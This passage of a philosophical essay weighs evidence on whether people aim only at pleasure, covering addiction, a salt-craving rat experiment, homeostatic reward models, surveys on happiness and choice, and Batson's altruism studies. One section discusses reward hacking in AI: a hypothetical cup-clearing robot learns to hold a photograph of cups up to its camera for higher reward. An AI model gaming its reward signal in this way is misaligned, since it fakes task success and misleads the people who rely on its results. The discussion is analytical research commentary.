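Addiction provides much more evidence, because it affects millions of people. Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, argue that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-react to drugs and to anything associated with them. An addict may then want a drug more and more without enjoying it any more than before. Addicts no doubt often take drugs to escape the misery of withdrawal, as a hedonist can point out, but this doesn't explain why people relapse months after withdrawal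 has ended, when they walk past a street where they used to buy heroin. The hedonist could reply that these people want to get rid of an unpleasant craving, but the craving is already a desire for the drug, so the wish to escape it can't be what produced it.

A better reply for the hedonist is that incentive salience isn't what philosophers mean by desire. Berridge and Robinson put "wanting" in quotation marks for a similar reason. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* quotes their caveat that this kind of wanting need not involve a conscious goal. A smoker may reach for a cigarette while sincerely wanting to give up. If hedonism is only about goals that people adopt after thinking, the smoker's action is not evidence against it. But then hedonism is a theory about only part of what people do, whereas Bentham claimed that pleasure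 and pain govern us "in all we do", which would include lighting the cigarette.

### A cue for something disgusting

A hedonist may also suspect that addicts are still pursuing the pleasure the drug gave them when it was new. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) designed an experiment in which there was no earlier pleasure to pursue. Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube would send a pulse of salt solution, about three times as strong as seawater, into their mouths. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

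One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that create a craving for salt. The rats had never been short of salt before. The next day the salt lever appeared again, but without any salt. The rats went to it at once, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had always found salt this strong disgusting. They were no keener than before on the sugar lever and still ignored the third one. When they tasted the salt later that day, they licked their lips. After their bodies had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted such strong salt again.

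The standard learning model does not predict this. If the cue has a learned value of −1, it should keep that value until the rat has some better experience of salt. Robinson and Berridge add a factor κ (kappa) for the state of the body, so that the cue's pull, when the salt follows directly, is

pull = learned value + log κ.

In the body's usual state, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the pull stays at −1. If salt deprivation raises log κ to 3, the pull becomes 2 without any new learning. The equation describes the result more than it explains it, because one can choose κ to fit and must apply it to salt alone, since the sugar lever's pull did not change. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* applies the same approach to a cue for sugar and amphetamine, a drug that stimulates dopamine release.

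The experiment is strong evidence that animals can want a thing they have never enjoyed, but weaker evidence that they can want something without feeling any pleasure at all. Over 80 per cent of the rats showed signs of liking before they had tasted any salt that day, towards the end of the salt lever's appearances. The lever, or the memory of saltiness it brought back, may have become pleasant as soon as they needed salt. The result is therefore compatible with the view that present pleasure moves animals to act.

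It also conflicts with some earlier findings. In other experiments, rats short of salt for the first time did not return to an action that had once produced salt until they had tasted salt again and found it good. Similarly, Dickinson's sick rat kept seeking sugar water until it tasted some. Robinson and Berridge think that a distinctive cue makes the difference. A cue can become attractive as soon as the body changes, but the value of a goal pursued from memory often doesn't change until the animal experiences the goal again. If that is right, felt pleasure is important for updating an animal's goals.

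### Reward and the needs of the body

The equation for prediction error treats r as given, but something has to decide what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose that an animal's primary rewards come from its bodily needs. The body keeps variables such as temperature, water and blood sugar near certain set points. The further they stray, the greater the animal's drive:

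D = (Σ |set point − present level|ⁿ)^(1/m).

The sum covers all the variables, and n and m are constants that control how fast drive grows. The reward from an outcome is how much it reduces drive, r = D(before) − D(after).

With n at 4 and m at 2, an animal that is 3 units short of water and otherwise comfortable has a drive of 9. The first unit of water reduces the drive to 4, which gives a reward of 5. The second unit gives a reward of 3 and the third a reward of 1. A fourth takes the animal past its set point and gives a reward of −1. If the animal is also 4 units short of food, the first unit of water gives a reward of only about 1.9, because hunger accounts for most of the drive. So the same drink can be a large reward, a small one or a punishment, depending on the animal's state when it drinks.

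Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises reward of this kind also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it discounts the future. The proof is short if time comes in steps. Add up the discounted rewards, each of which is the drive at one moment minus the drive at the next, and the total is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The animal can't change its starting drive D₀, so it gets the most reward by making its later drives small as soon as possible. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, however dangerous the body's state became in between.

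On this theory, an animal estimates the benefit of a meal from its taste and smell, because it can't wait until the food is digested to find out. Thirsty animals in one experiment worked for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach. Saccharin is rewarding even though it has no calories, because it tastes like something that has them. To explain why people keep eating very rich food when they are full, Keramati and Gutkin add a reward for palatability that doesn't depend on need.

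Rats' response to salt fits the theory well. According to *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty taste lowered the activity of their dopamine neurons below its usual level when the rats had enough sodium. When they were short of sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than the researchers had seen with sugar. This kind of reward may be felt pleasure, since Cabanac's subjects found warmth pleasant only when they were cold, but the theory works whether or not the animal feels anything.

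Homeostatic reward is also literally self-centred. Every variable in the sum belongs to the animal's own body, and another animal's thirst counts only if it upsets one of those variables. This is probably the best biological support egoism can get, but it has two limits. First, people are rewarded by more than meeting bodily needs. Curiosity, company and a child's smile have no obvious set point, and a theory that added one for each would explain very little. Second, and more importantly, Keramati and Gutkin describe where the reward signal comes from, but not what an animal that learns from it will end up wanting.

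### Learning from reward and aiming at it

Suppose engineers build a robot to put dirty cups in a sink. A camera counts the cups, and the software adds 1 to the robot's reward for each. The robot gets better at the task. It may have come to aim at cups in the sink, at a high count from the camera, or at a high reward. These three things always went together during training, so the update rule strengthened whatever produced them and could not favour one aim over the others. Unplugging the camera might show which aim the robot has. A robot that wants cups in the sink will carry on, whereas one that wants a high count will try to plug the camera back in.

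The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the general point in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward changes a learner by strengthening the processes that led to the reward. A learner may form the idea of reward and try to get more, but this process doesn't guarantee that it will. In the equation for δ, the error adjusts the value of the light. The monkey doesn't have to know about the error or want it to be large. If it did want large errors, it would have to look for surprises.

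An answer to the forum question *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* applies the same idea to people, and describes values as strategies that once led to reward in particular circumstances. On this view, people dislike the thought of wireheading (stimulating one's own reward system directly) because their existing strategies would no longer determine what they do. Another contributor replied that people avoid it for the sake of pleasure, since someone lying in bliss is easy prey and may get less pleasure in the long run. That would not explain why many people refuse Nozick's experience machine, where the bliss is guaranteed. But the claim that existing strategies produce the aversion to wireheading is speculative, and nobody in the discussion offered an experiment to support it.

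Turner's argument faces a serious objection. A learner that plans ahead compares the values it has learned for different plans, and training keeps moving those values closer to the reward each plan brings. Suppose the robot values putting a cup in the sink at 1, and holding a photograph of many cups in front of the camera would bring a reward of 5. At first the robot ignores the photograph, because it has never tried that plan and values it at 0. But if it tries the plan once by accident, with α at 0.5, the value rises to 2.5, and the robot prefers the photograph from then on. Engineers might block that trick, but there will be others. After enough training in enough different situations, reward may be the only thing all successful plans have in common, and a robot that aims at reward will then do best.

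Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might learn, accepts much of this. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he compares the tendency to a river flowing into the sea. But he adds that a learner that understands its situation can stop the process early by avoiding experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes has never smoked, for example, because he doesn't want to become addicted. Someone who has spent years campaigning for nuclear disarmament would turn down a drug that made him blissfully content with the world as it is, because he wants the campaign to succeed. These examples show how a desire could survive, but they don't refute hedonism, since a hedonist can say that Byrnes avoids smoking because he expects addiction to be miserable.

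Byrnes suggests that compassion may survive in another way. People learn what suffering looks like from others who are physically present. When nobody is there, the brain still recognises suffering but stops adjusting its idea of what suffering looks like. If it kept adjusting, people could gradually learn to be callous towards strangers who can never reward or punish them. Byrnes says that he would not destroy a distant planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever know. But he adds that thinking about their suffering would hurt him as much as stubbing his toe, and a hedonist will want to know whether he refuses for the aliens' sake or to spare himself the pain. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, inferred mostly from how people behave.

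People seem to lie somewhere between Turner's picture and the objection. They stop wanting many things that no longer reward them, and a person with depression may lose interest in music for that reason. Some who try heroin rearrange their lives around it. But after decades of learning from reward, most people have no particular wish to stimulate their reward systems directly, and few parents would exchange a child for the feeling of having one. So reward can train a creature for a lifetime without becoming what it wants. We can't work out from the equations how often this happens, in people or in machines.

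### The hedonism that survives

Garson's version of hedonism does best. In it, pleasure shapes people's desires without being what they ultimately want. Animals do change what they pursue after tasting something and enjoying it, or finding that it has turned disgusting. But even this version needs weakening, because Garson thought that a desire would soon disappear if it stopped going together with pleasure, and addiction suggests that some desires can outlast the enjoyment for years. The salt experiment also shows that an animal can be strongly drawn to something before it has ever enjoyed it. That leaves pleasure as one of several things that create and maintain desires.

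The view that a pleasant thought moves people to act is less well supported. It can explain the salt-deprived rats, which may have found the lever pleasant. But it does not easily explain the dopamine-depleted rats, which seemed to enjoy sugar but did nothing to get it, or addicts who feel drawn to a drug they no longer much like.

None of this refutes the view that people aim at future pleasure when they stop and think. Most of the evidence comes from rats, monkeys and mice responding to levers, lights and tones, which is very different from a person choosing a career or a husband. But the equations for reward learning work without assuming that the learner aims at pleasure, which further weakens the argument from learning. To show that people deliberately aim at pleasure, a hedonist has to look at what they choose when they expect one option to feel better and another to serve something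 else they care about.

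## Whether people choose what they expect to feel best

A simple way to test whether people choose what they expect to feel best is to describe two options and ask which would make them happier and which they would choose. If psychological hedonism is true and people aim only at their own pleasure, the two answers should match, apart from slips. Hedonism is about expected pleasure, so a deliberate mismatch counts against it even if the person is wrong about which option would make them happier. A match is weaker evidence, because people usually expect to enjoy getting what they want. A woman who wants to see her family for its own sake will usually expect to enjoy seeing them, so her answers will match whether or not pleasure is her aim.

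### Jobs, sleep and Thanksgiving

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 Americans questions of this kind: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. In one of the 13 scenarios, people chose between a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed seven and a half hours' sleep a night and one paying $140,000 that allowed six.

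On average, people chose the option they thought would make them happier 83 per cent of the time. In the choice between sleep and income, 13 per cent of the Denver patients, 8 per cent of the national sample and 24 per cent of the students chose the option they thought would make them less happy. Nearly all of these people chose the money over the sleep.

The students answered the widest range of questions. The figures below leave out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

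| What they chose | What they thought would make them happier | Share of students | Share with the opposite mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A practical career | Following their passion | 35% | 3% |
| More income | More sleep | 23% | 1% |
| A highly selective college | A more sociable college | 22% | 3% |
| Socialising | Sleep | 17% | 6% |
| A career with more income | A career that leaves a legacy | 17% | 8% |
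| A birthday | A concert | 15% | 7% |
| A higher income | A higher income relative to others | 14% | 2% |
| More money | More time | 14% | 5% |
| Saving the air fare | Going home for Thanksgiving | 12% | 5% |
| An orange | An apple | 3% | 2% |

Benjamin and colleagues included the choice of fruit as a check on their method, because little besides enjoyment should matter to it, and people almost always chose the fruit they expected to make them happier. Choice and expected happiness matched much less often for careers. Seventy per cent of the students chose the practical career, and half of those thought they would be happier following their passion. The researchers based this scenario and three others on the recent decisions that students listed as their most important, and all four were among the scenarios in which expected happiness predicted choice least well.

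Careless answers would create mismatches between what people say they would choose and what they expect to make them happier. These would go in each direction about equally often if the two questions were equally hard. If one question was harder, the mismatches could lean one way, but no consistent difference in difficulty explains the results in all the scenarios. Asking one person both questions may also suggest that the answers should differ, so the researchers asked some people only one. Among these people, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 among people asked both. Asking both questions may therefore have produced about a third of the gap.

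Asking about only one income can also miss people who would give up some happiness if the income were different. Some of the Denver patients answered the question about legacy and income three times, with a different income each time. About 12 per cent gave mismatched answers at each income, but 22 per cent did so at least once.

### What people gave up happiness for

The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life, such as health, fun and social status. Benjamin and colleagues represent a choice as maximising

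U(H(X), X),

where H is the person's own expected happiness and X stands for everything else about the option. X appears twice because a sense of purpose, for example, can make people happier and can also attract them for its own sake. If people care only about their happiness, the second X makes no difference, and the other 11 aspects should not help to predict choices once we know which option people expect to make them happier.

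Considerations other than people's own happiness also helped predict their choices. The researchers measured how far each one-point difference on a seven-point comparison scale moved people along a six-point scale of choice. Own happiness had a weight of 0.46. The next largest weights were 0.12 for purpose, 0.08 each for the family's happiness and for control over one's life, and 0.06 for status. Suppose a student thinks one job is a point better for her happiness, while the other is two points better for purpose, two for control and one for her family's happiness. The second job's advantages add up to 0.24 + 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.48, just enough to outweigh the 0.46 for her own happiness and tip her towards it.

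A hedonist can point out that happiness had by far the largest weight. It explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices by itself, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. But the researchers think the figure for happiness is probably too high, because much of what people want for its own sake also makes them happy. If students want something that the survey left out, and getting it would also please them, the analysis attributes all of its influence on their choices to happiness. Happiness was also less dominant in the choice between passion and career, where its weight was 0.27, compared with 0.21 for family happiness, 0.17 for purpose and 0.16 for status.

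Most of these competing goals are compatible with the wider kind of egoism, because a student who gives up happiness for status or control is still pursuing a good of her own. Family happiness is the exception, if she wants it for her family's sake.

The researchers also asked some of the students two questions about whole societies. The first was whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990. Most preferred 1990 and thought it would make them happier, but among those who chose the year they expected to be less happy in, more chose 1990 than 1950. The second was whether they would prefer a world with or without the political and economic freedoms that women have gained. Again, more students gave up happiness for the freedoms than gave up the freedoms for happiness. Nobody can act on a preference about when to be born, so these answers may reflect what students approve of more than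 what motivates them.

### The hedonist's replies

People often misjudge what will make them happy. *Ecological Engineering*, a paper on how people can arrange their surroundings to suit their goals, attributes this partly to people not realising how quickly they get used to things. It treats their strong preference for income as evidence that they believe more income will make them happier. In the survey, Benjamin and colleagues asked people for their forecasts directly, and in all seven scenarios that offered more money or income, people favoured it more in their choices than in their forecasts. A hedonist can use mistaken forecasts to explain why many choices leave people less happy than they expected, but not why people choose an option they expect to make them less happy.

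The reply that people seek long-term happiness fits the choice of career better, since a student may expect dull training to lead to a comfortable middle age. But mismatches occurred in 22 per cent of cases both when the question asked about happiness in life as a whole and when it asked about happiness in the few minutes after choosing. The reply holds only if students who were asked about their whole lives thought mainly about the near future. They may have, since nobody asked them to estimate their happiness year by year and add it up.

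Among the Denver patients, the mismatch rate was 17 per cent when the question was about happiness and 11 per cent when it was about satisfaction with life. The lower rate supports hedonism less than it seems to, because people can be satisfied with a life for reasons other than how it feels.

Some people may choose against their own happiness out of weakness, like a student who goes out when she would be happier asleep. To test this, Benjamin and colleagues also asked many people which option they would want themselves to choose. The answer differed from their predicted choice in 28 per cent of cases. But aspects of life other than happiness still helped to explain choices when the researchers excluded those cases, and when they analysed what people wanted to choose.

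The psychologist Christopher Hsee has a different explanation, which he calls lay rationalism. He thinks people mistakenly give too little weight to how they will feel, and too much to things that look like solid reasons, such as a larger sum of money. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students about any mismatches, only 7 per cent called them a mistake, though 23 per cent expected to regret them. People are not impartial judges of their own choices, so Hsee may still be right. If he is, people ought to pay more attention to pleasure, but that advice assumes they are not already maximising expected pleasure.

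The more serious weakness is that all these choices were imaginary. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the same four economists surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital posts where they hoped to train. These rankings help decide where young doctors will spend several years. The trade-offs in the rankings, such as how much prestige counted, differed substantially from those in the students' forecasts of their own well-being. The differences were larger for happiness than for life satisfaction, even when the researchers added up expected happiness over time. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* says of the group's research that even very well-informed and intelligent people don't always put happiness first. The 2014 study answers the objection about imaginary choices and partly answers the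 one about the longer run.

Three of the four economists and Nichole Szembrot asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between bundles of different aspects of well-being. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014) reports that people gave high weights to happiness and life satisfaction, but also to family, health, security, freedom and living by their values. These choices were imaginary too, so people didn't have to give anything up to get what they preferred. But they do suggest that the Cornell students were not alone in being willing to trade happiness for other things.

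### Mood and the washing-up

Surveys about careers leave out most of what people do in a day. Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (*Hedonism and the choice of everyday activities*, 2016) used a French-language phone app to ask people at random times how they felt, from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy), and which of 25 activities they were doing. The analysis covered 28,212 volunteers who had answered at least twice within 12 hours.

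The researchers compared three ideas about when people do unpleasant but useful things. The first is that people enjoy themselves whenever their duties allow, in which case their mood should not predict what they do next. The second is that people attend to their feelings only when these are strong, in which case they should seek pleasant activities when they feel very bad or very good. The third, which the researchers call hedonic flexibility, is that people cheer themselves up when they feel low and turn to useful tasks when they feel well enough to bear them.

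The results fitted the third idea. When people's mood was 10 points lower, the odds that they would be doing sport a few hours later were 13 per cent higher. When it was 10 points higher, the odds that they would be working were 5 per cent higher. The model predicts that on a Sunday afternoon, an average person has a 4.3 per cent chance of being out in nature if they were very unhappy that morning (a mood of 10), and a 2.1 per cent chance if they were very happy (a mood of 90). Their chance of doing housework is 4.4 per cent if they were unhappy and 5.6 per cent if they were happy. Mood predicted sport, drinking and chatting better than the day or the hour did, but the day and the hour better predicted who would be at work.

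These figures are hard to trust because Taquet and colleagues adjusted for people's mood at the later time, so in effect they compared people who ended up feeling the same. Suppose that mood has no influence on what people do, that a walk always raises it by 10 points and that housework always lowers it by 10. Of the people who end up at 60, the walkers must have started at 50 and the people who did housework at 70. It will then wrongly look as if the walkers went out because they felt low. The researchers made the adjustment to make sure later mood did not explain the link between earlier mood and activity, but it can create the kind of link they found. They also checked that the daily sequence of activities did not explain their results, but they kept the adjustment in that check.

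*Savoring the present*, a paper on positive emotions in everyday life, cites further studies with similar results. In one, people sought pleasant company when they felt bad, and preferred to be alone or in less pleasant company when they felt good. In *Mood Homeostasis, Low Mood, and History of Depression*, Taquet, Quoidbach and colleagues (2020) used the app's data again, along with a second large survey. They found that people who were generally low, or had a history of depression, did less to steady their mood through their choice of activities. So the people with the most to gain from cheering themselves up seem to do it least. A hedonist can suggest that these people expect less pleasure from a walk or a chat. Researchers could test this by asking them beforehand how much they expect to enjoy it.

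Even if mood affects activities in the way the researchers think, the pattern is compatible with hedonism. A man who does the washing-up when he is cheerful may want a pleasanter week, or he may do it because it is his turn or his wife is tired. The app recorded how people felt and what they did, but not what they expected to feel or why they did it. Taquet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the unpleasant activities made people happier years later. To test the hedonist's explanation, researchers would have to ask people who were about to start the housework whether something else would leave them happier over the following week or month.

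### Choosing to feel bad

Some people try to feel worse. Maya Tamir, Christopher Mitchell and James Gross tested this in *Hedonic and Instrumental Motives in Anger Regulation* (2008) by telling people that they were about to play either a confrontational or a peaceful computer game. Those who expected the confrontational game were keener on activities that would make them angry, such as listening to angry music, than those who expected the peaceful one. They showed no such preference for exciting activities, so they were not just seeking excitement. Anger improved people's performance in the confrontational game but not in the peaceful one.

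This refutes the idea that people always choose whatever feels best at the moment, but few hedonists since Epicurus have believed that. A player may want to be angry in order to win, and want to win because winning is fun. The experiment tested whether anger was useful, not why players wanted to win. In a stricter test, participants would face a confrontation in which anger helps somebody else but leaves the angry person feeling worse overall, and they would report beforehand how they expected to feel.

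In a stranger case, Hsee and Bowen Ruan found that people risked unpleasant experiences that had no apparent use. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), they left people waiting in a room with trick pens, some of which gave an electric shock when clicked. People who didn't know which pens would shock them clicked more pens than people who did, although both groups could have avoided every shock by leaving the pens alone. In another experiment, people pressed more buttons when they could not tell whether a button would play an unpleasant sound, and felt worse afterwards.

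A hedonist could reply that curiosity is itself uncomfortable, and that people accepted a small risk of pain to get rid of it. Their lower mood after the sounds suggests that the unpleasantness outweighed any relief, but they may have expected the opposite. Hsee and Ruan came closer to testing this when they asked some people to predict how they would feel before they chose. These people were less likely to satisfy their curiosity. If the others had already been weighing the expected relief against the expected unpleasantness, asking people to predict their feelings should have made little difference. It seems more likely that those who were not asked wanted to know what would happen and had not considered how they would feel. The people who did consider it give hedonism some support, since their forecasts apparently changed what they did.

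Those who went ahead might still have wanted only relief from their curiosity. If so, a distraction that reliably ended the curiosity should suit them as well as an answer, just as a calming pill should suit a parent who wants only to be rid of distress. Researchers could test this by offering people a choice between the distraction and the answer.

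## Whether concern for others is really concern for oneself

The psychologist Daniel Batson tested whether people help others only to end their own distress. Someone with that motive should be just as willing to stop watching a stranger suffer as to help. Batson and his colleagues therefore let people choose between helping and leaving, and varied how easy it was to leave.

In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) challenged egoism by arguing that empathic concern, a feeling of sympathy and tenderness towards someone in need, produces an ultimate desire for that person's good. They did not claim that all help comes from this desire.

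### Elaine and the electric shocks

In 1981, Batson's group published an experiment in which 44 female students at the University of Kansas each watched a young woman called Elaine do a memory task while receiving electric shocks. The students seemed to be watching her on closed-circuit television, but the footage was a recording and Elaine was acting. After two rounds she appeared to be suffering, and she explained that a childhood accident with an electric fence had made her react badly to shocks. The experimenter then asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place.

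Half of the students had to watch only the first two rounds, so they could refuse and leave, while the others would have to watch Elaine to the end if they refused. To vary how much the students felt for Elaine, the researchers had also shown each of them a questionnaire she had supposedly filled in, with answers either very similar to the student's own or very different.

In a second experiment, 48 women took a harmless pill before watching Elaine. Some expected the pill to make them feel warm and sensitive, so they attributed any tenderness to the pill and thought that Elaine had mainly made them uneasy. Others expected it to make them uneasy, and concluded that they mainly felt sympathy for Elaine.

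| | Took Elaine's place when leaving was easy | Took her place when leaving was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike the student | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like the student | 91% | 82% |
| Student felt mainly uneasy | 33% | 75% |
| Student felt mainly sympathy | 83% | 58% |

Students who felt little sympathy behaved as the egoist predicts. Most helped if they would otherwise have had to go on watching, and most left if they could. Sympathetic students helped at least as often when leaving was easy as when it was hard. Each percentage describes only 11 or 12 women, so we shouldn't read much into the fall from 83 to 58 per cent, a difference of three students. But when leaving was easy, 10 of 11 sympathetic students helped (91 per cent), compared with 2 of 11 who felt little sympathy (18 per cent), and chance would very rarely produce so large a difference.

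The egoist can reply that students who left the room would still remember Elaine, so a sympathetic student might help to avoid lying awake thinking about her. In 2009 Eric Stocks, David Lishner and Stephanie Decker tested this by leading some people to expect that they would soon forget the person in need. Sympathetic people still helped. This is about as close as an experiment has come to offering a parent a calming pill, and it counts heavily against the idea that people help only to relieve their own distress.

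Even when people want a stranger's good for its own sake, that concern may be weaker than their desire for their own comfort. In a 1983 study, Batson's group told students that the shocks they would take in the other woman's place would be clearly painful. Even those who felt mainly sympathy now tended to leave when they could.

### Sadness, guilt and shared joy

In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article by psychologists who worked on these experiments, calls the wish to reduce one's own distress the most popular egoistic explanation of sympathetic helping. People might also help in order to avoid something unpleasant, such as guilt or disapproval, or to gain something pleasant, such as pride.

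The social psychologist Robert Cialdini thought that sympathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. In 1987 he and his colleagues gave people a pill and told them it would freeze their mood for a while. If sad people help in order to feel better, they have no reason to help when they think their mood can't improve. Sympathetic people who believed in the pill did help less. But David Schroeder and colleagues found little effect with a similar procedure in 1988. Batson's group promised some people a film that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. Sympathetic people who expected the film helped just as much as those who didn't.

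John Dovidio, Judith Allen and Schroeder ran a neater test in 1990. They got people to sympathise with a woman over one of her two problems, then offered them a chance to help her with either that problem or the other one. Any good deed should relieve sadness, but sympathy increased helping only with the problem that had aroused it.

To test whether sympathetic people help in order to avoid guilt, Batson's group gave people excuses not to help. In one study, some people learned that most of those asked before them had refused. This made unsympathetic people less willing to help but had little effect on sympathetic people. In a different kind of study, people named the colours in which words appeared, which takes longer when a word relates to something already on their minds. Among sympathetic people, those who were slower on words about the victim's situation were more likely to help, while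 being slower on words about guilt or praise did not predict helping. This test shows what people had on their minds, which is only a clue to what they ultimately wanted, since someone who wants a promotion may think mostly about the work.

People might also help because they look forward to sharing the other person's relief. Batson's group offered people an update on a woman in need and told them how likely she was to be doing better. Someone looking for shared joy should want the update more when good news is more likely. Sympathetic people did not show this pattern.

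Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997), in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, object to testing selfish motives one at a time. Guilt may matter in one experiment and sadness in another, so an experimenter who removes guilt from the first and sadness from the second has not shown that either experiment was free of selfish motives. The objection is fair, but the pluralist still has the simpler explanation, because an egoist who relies on the objection has to suppose that each time an experimenter removes one selfish motive, a different one takes over and always produces the behaviour that concern for the victim would have produced.

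Disproving egoism would not prove that the helpers cared about Elaine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that people may have an ultimate desire to do their duty or obey God. A student who took the shocks because she thought she ought to would be acting neither egoistically nor altruistically. The experiments make this explanation less likely for the sympathetic students, since duty applies equally to people who are unlike us, but they do not rule it out.

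### Seeing oneself in the other person

Cialdini and colleagues proposed instead that sympathy goes with a feeling of oneness, in which people see part of themselves in someone else. If so, helping that person may be a way of helping oneself. The researchers asked 90 students to imagine that a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would give. They could offer nothing, a guide to apartments, a few hours' driving or a place to stay, among other options. They also rated their sympathy, sadness, distress and sense of oneness. In this study and two more, sympathy no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account.

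The participants were responding to imaginary evictions and never had to give the help they promised. People also feel both oneness and sympathy most strongly for those they are close to, so the two ratings overlap heavily and a statistical analysis can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. Batson and several colleagues responded in the same year with experiments in which sympathy for strangers increased helping, and a merging of self and other did not explain the increase.

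A more basic problem with the proposal is that feeling at one with someone doesn't by itself make the desire to help her egoistic. Cialdini and colleagues say that people do not confuse their own bodies or circumstances with the other person's. A student who takes in her evicted sister, for example, knows which of them has lost a home. She wants her sister to have somewhere to sleep, perhaps because she feels at one with her. To show that this desire is egoistic, one would have to show that she wants it for the sake of something that will happen to herself.

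Cialdini and colleagues also appeal to evolution. Relatives share genes, and people tend to feel close to those who seem like relatives, so by helping them, people may be favouring copies of their own genes. This may well explain why sympathy evolved, but it doesn't show what the student with the evicted sister wants.

### A parent built by natural selection

Evolution may nevertheless give some evidence about motives. In *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson ask how natural selection would have got human parents to look after their children. It might have made parents care about their children's welfare for its own sake. Or it might have made them want only their own pleasure, but feel good when their children do well and bad when their children do badly. It might have done both. Parental care spreads the parent's genes, so this argument doesn't depend on whether evolution can favour creatures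 that sacrifice their own reproductive success.

Natural selection can act only on mechanisms that have already appeared, and it tends to favour those that are reliable and use little energy. Sober and Wilson see no reason to think that direct concern for a child would have been less likely to appear than hedonism, or would have used more energy. They think it would have been more reliable, because a hedonistic parent who notices that the child is in trouble must also feel bad about it and believe that helping will end the bad feeling. If noticing led to enough distress 95 per cent of the time, and that distress led to help 95 per cent of the time, the parent would help about 90 per cent of the time.

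Stich (2006) replies in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* that evolution often uses feelings in this way. People could have evolved an ultimate desire to take cover whenever they believed they were in danger, but they evolved fear instead. Fear needs careful adjustment too, since a tiger on the path must frighten people much more than the thought of stubbing a toe as they run away. The philosopher Edouard Machery adds that direct concern would also need adjustment, because parents have other ultimate desires and concern for the child must usually outweigh them.

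Sober and Wilson also argue that a parent with both altruistic and self-interested motives would help more reliably than a parent with only one kind. If each motive independently led the parent to help on 90 per cent of occasions, together they would do so on 99 per cent. Stich answers that backups take resources to build and run, and that they often don't evolve. People have only one heart, for example. Nobody has worked out what resources a second motive for parental care would take, so this argument doesn't settle much.

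Stich takes their remaining argument more seriously. A parent who cares for a child only for pleasure should stop if caring turns out to be unpleasant. The motive depends on a belief such as "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad", which a few months of broken nights could undermine. A parent who simply wants the child to be well does not need this belief.

But Stich thinks evolution could have made it impossible for parents to lose the belief that helping their child will make them feel better. The mind seems to contain states, which he calls sub-doxastic, that work somewhat like beliefs but don't respond to evidence. One example is the rules of grammar that people follow without being able to state them. Someone with a mistaken theory of English grammar can still speak English perfectly well. If a state of this kind links helping the child with the parent's feelings, the parent will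 always want to help, but only as a means to feeling better. Stich claims only that Sober and Wilson have not ruled this out.

Suppose that such parents can choose between helping and taking a calming pill. If the fixed state represents only that helping will end their present distress, they could still learn that the pill ends it too, and take the pill. Evolution would then have to block every easier way to get relief. If the fixed state represents that they will feel bad unless they help, even if they do something else, they will refuse the pill, because evidence that it works cannot change that state. These parents would behave exactly like parents who care directly about their children, and wouldn't know that they were hedonists. Stich's reply therefore saves hedonism from the evolutionary argument by making hedonism much harder to test.

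His reply also bears on Batson's experiments. Sober and Wilson thought these experiments had not settled the dispute, but their own argument, like the experiments, assumes that people drop a means when it stops serving their ends or they find an easier one. A student with the right kind of fixed state would help Elaine however easy it was to leave. But most of the unsympathetic students left, so the fixed state would have to operate only when people feel sympathy. That is possible, but nobody has independent evidence for it.

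In *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2013), Stich still thought it far from clear that people have any ultimate desires for others' good. Armin Schulz, who reassessed the dispute in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*, has since argued that a direct desire to help saves a creature the time and energy of working out, each time, whether helping will serve its own interests. This looks more promising than the argument from reliability, because the hedonist would still have an extra step to take even if there were a fixed link between helping and pleasure, though it is unknown how much time and energy that step takes.

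Schulz and Gualtiero Piccinini also distinguish desires for others' good by where they come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a desire someone acquired because it brought rewards has a selfish source, though they still count it as a kind of altruism. But where a desire came from does not settle what the person now ultimately wants.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the evolutionary argument. Together, the two make it likely that some concern for others is ultimate, although an egoist can still combine explanations or appeal to states that would be hard to detect in experiments.

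### Giving money to a stranger

If people do care about others for their own sakes, we can ask how much. The earlier formula for selfhood bias gave a person's own good the weight w and another person's good a weight of 1. Dividing everything by w leaves the ranking of outcomes the same and gives the form that economists generally use,

U = own payoff + a × other person's payoff,

where a is 1/w. An egoist has an a of 0 and an impartial person has an a of 1.

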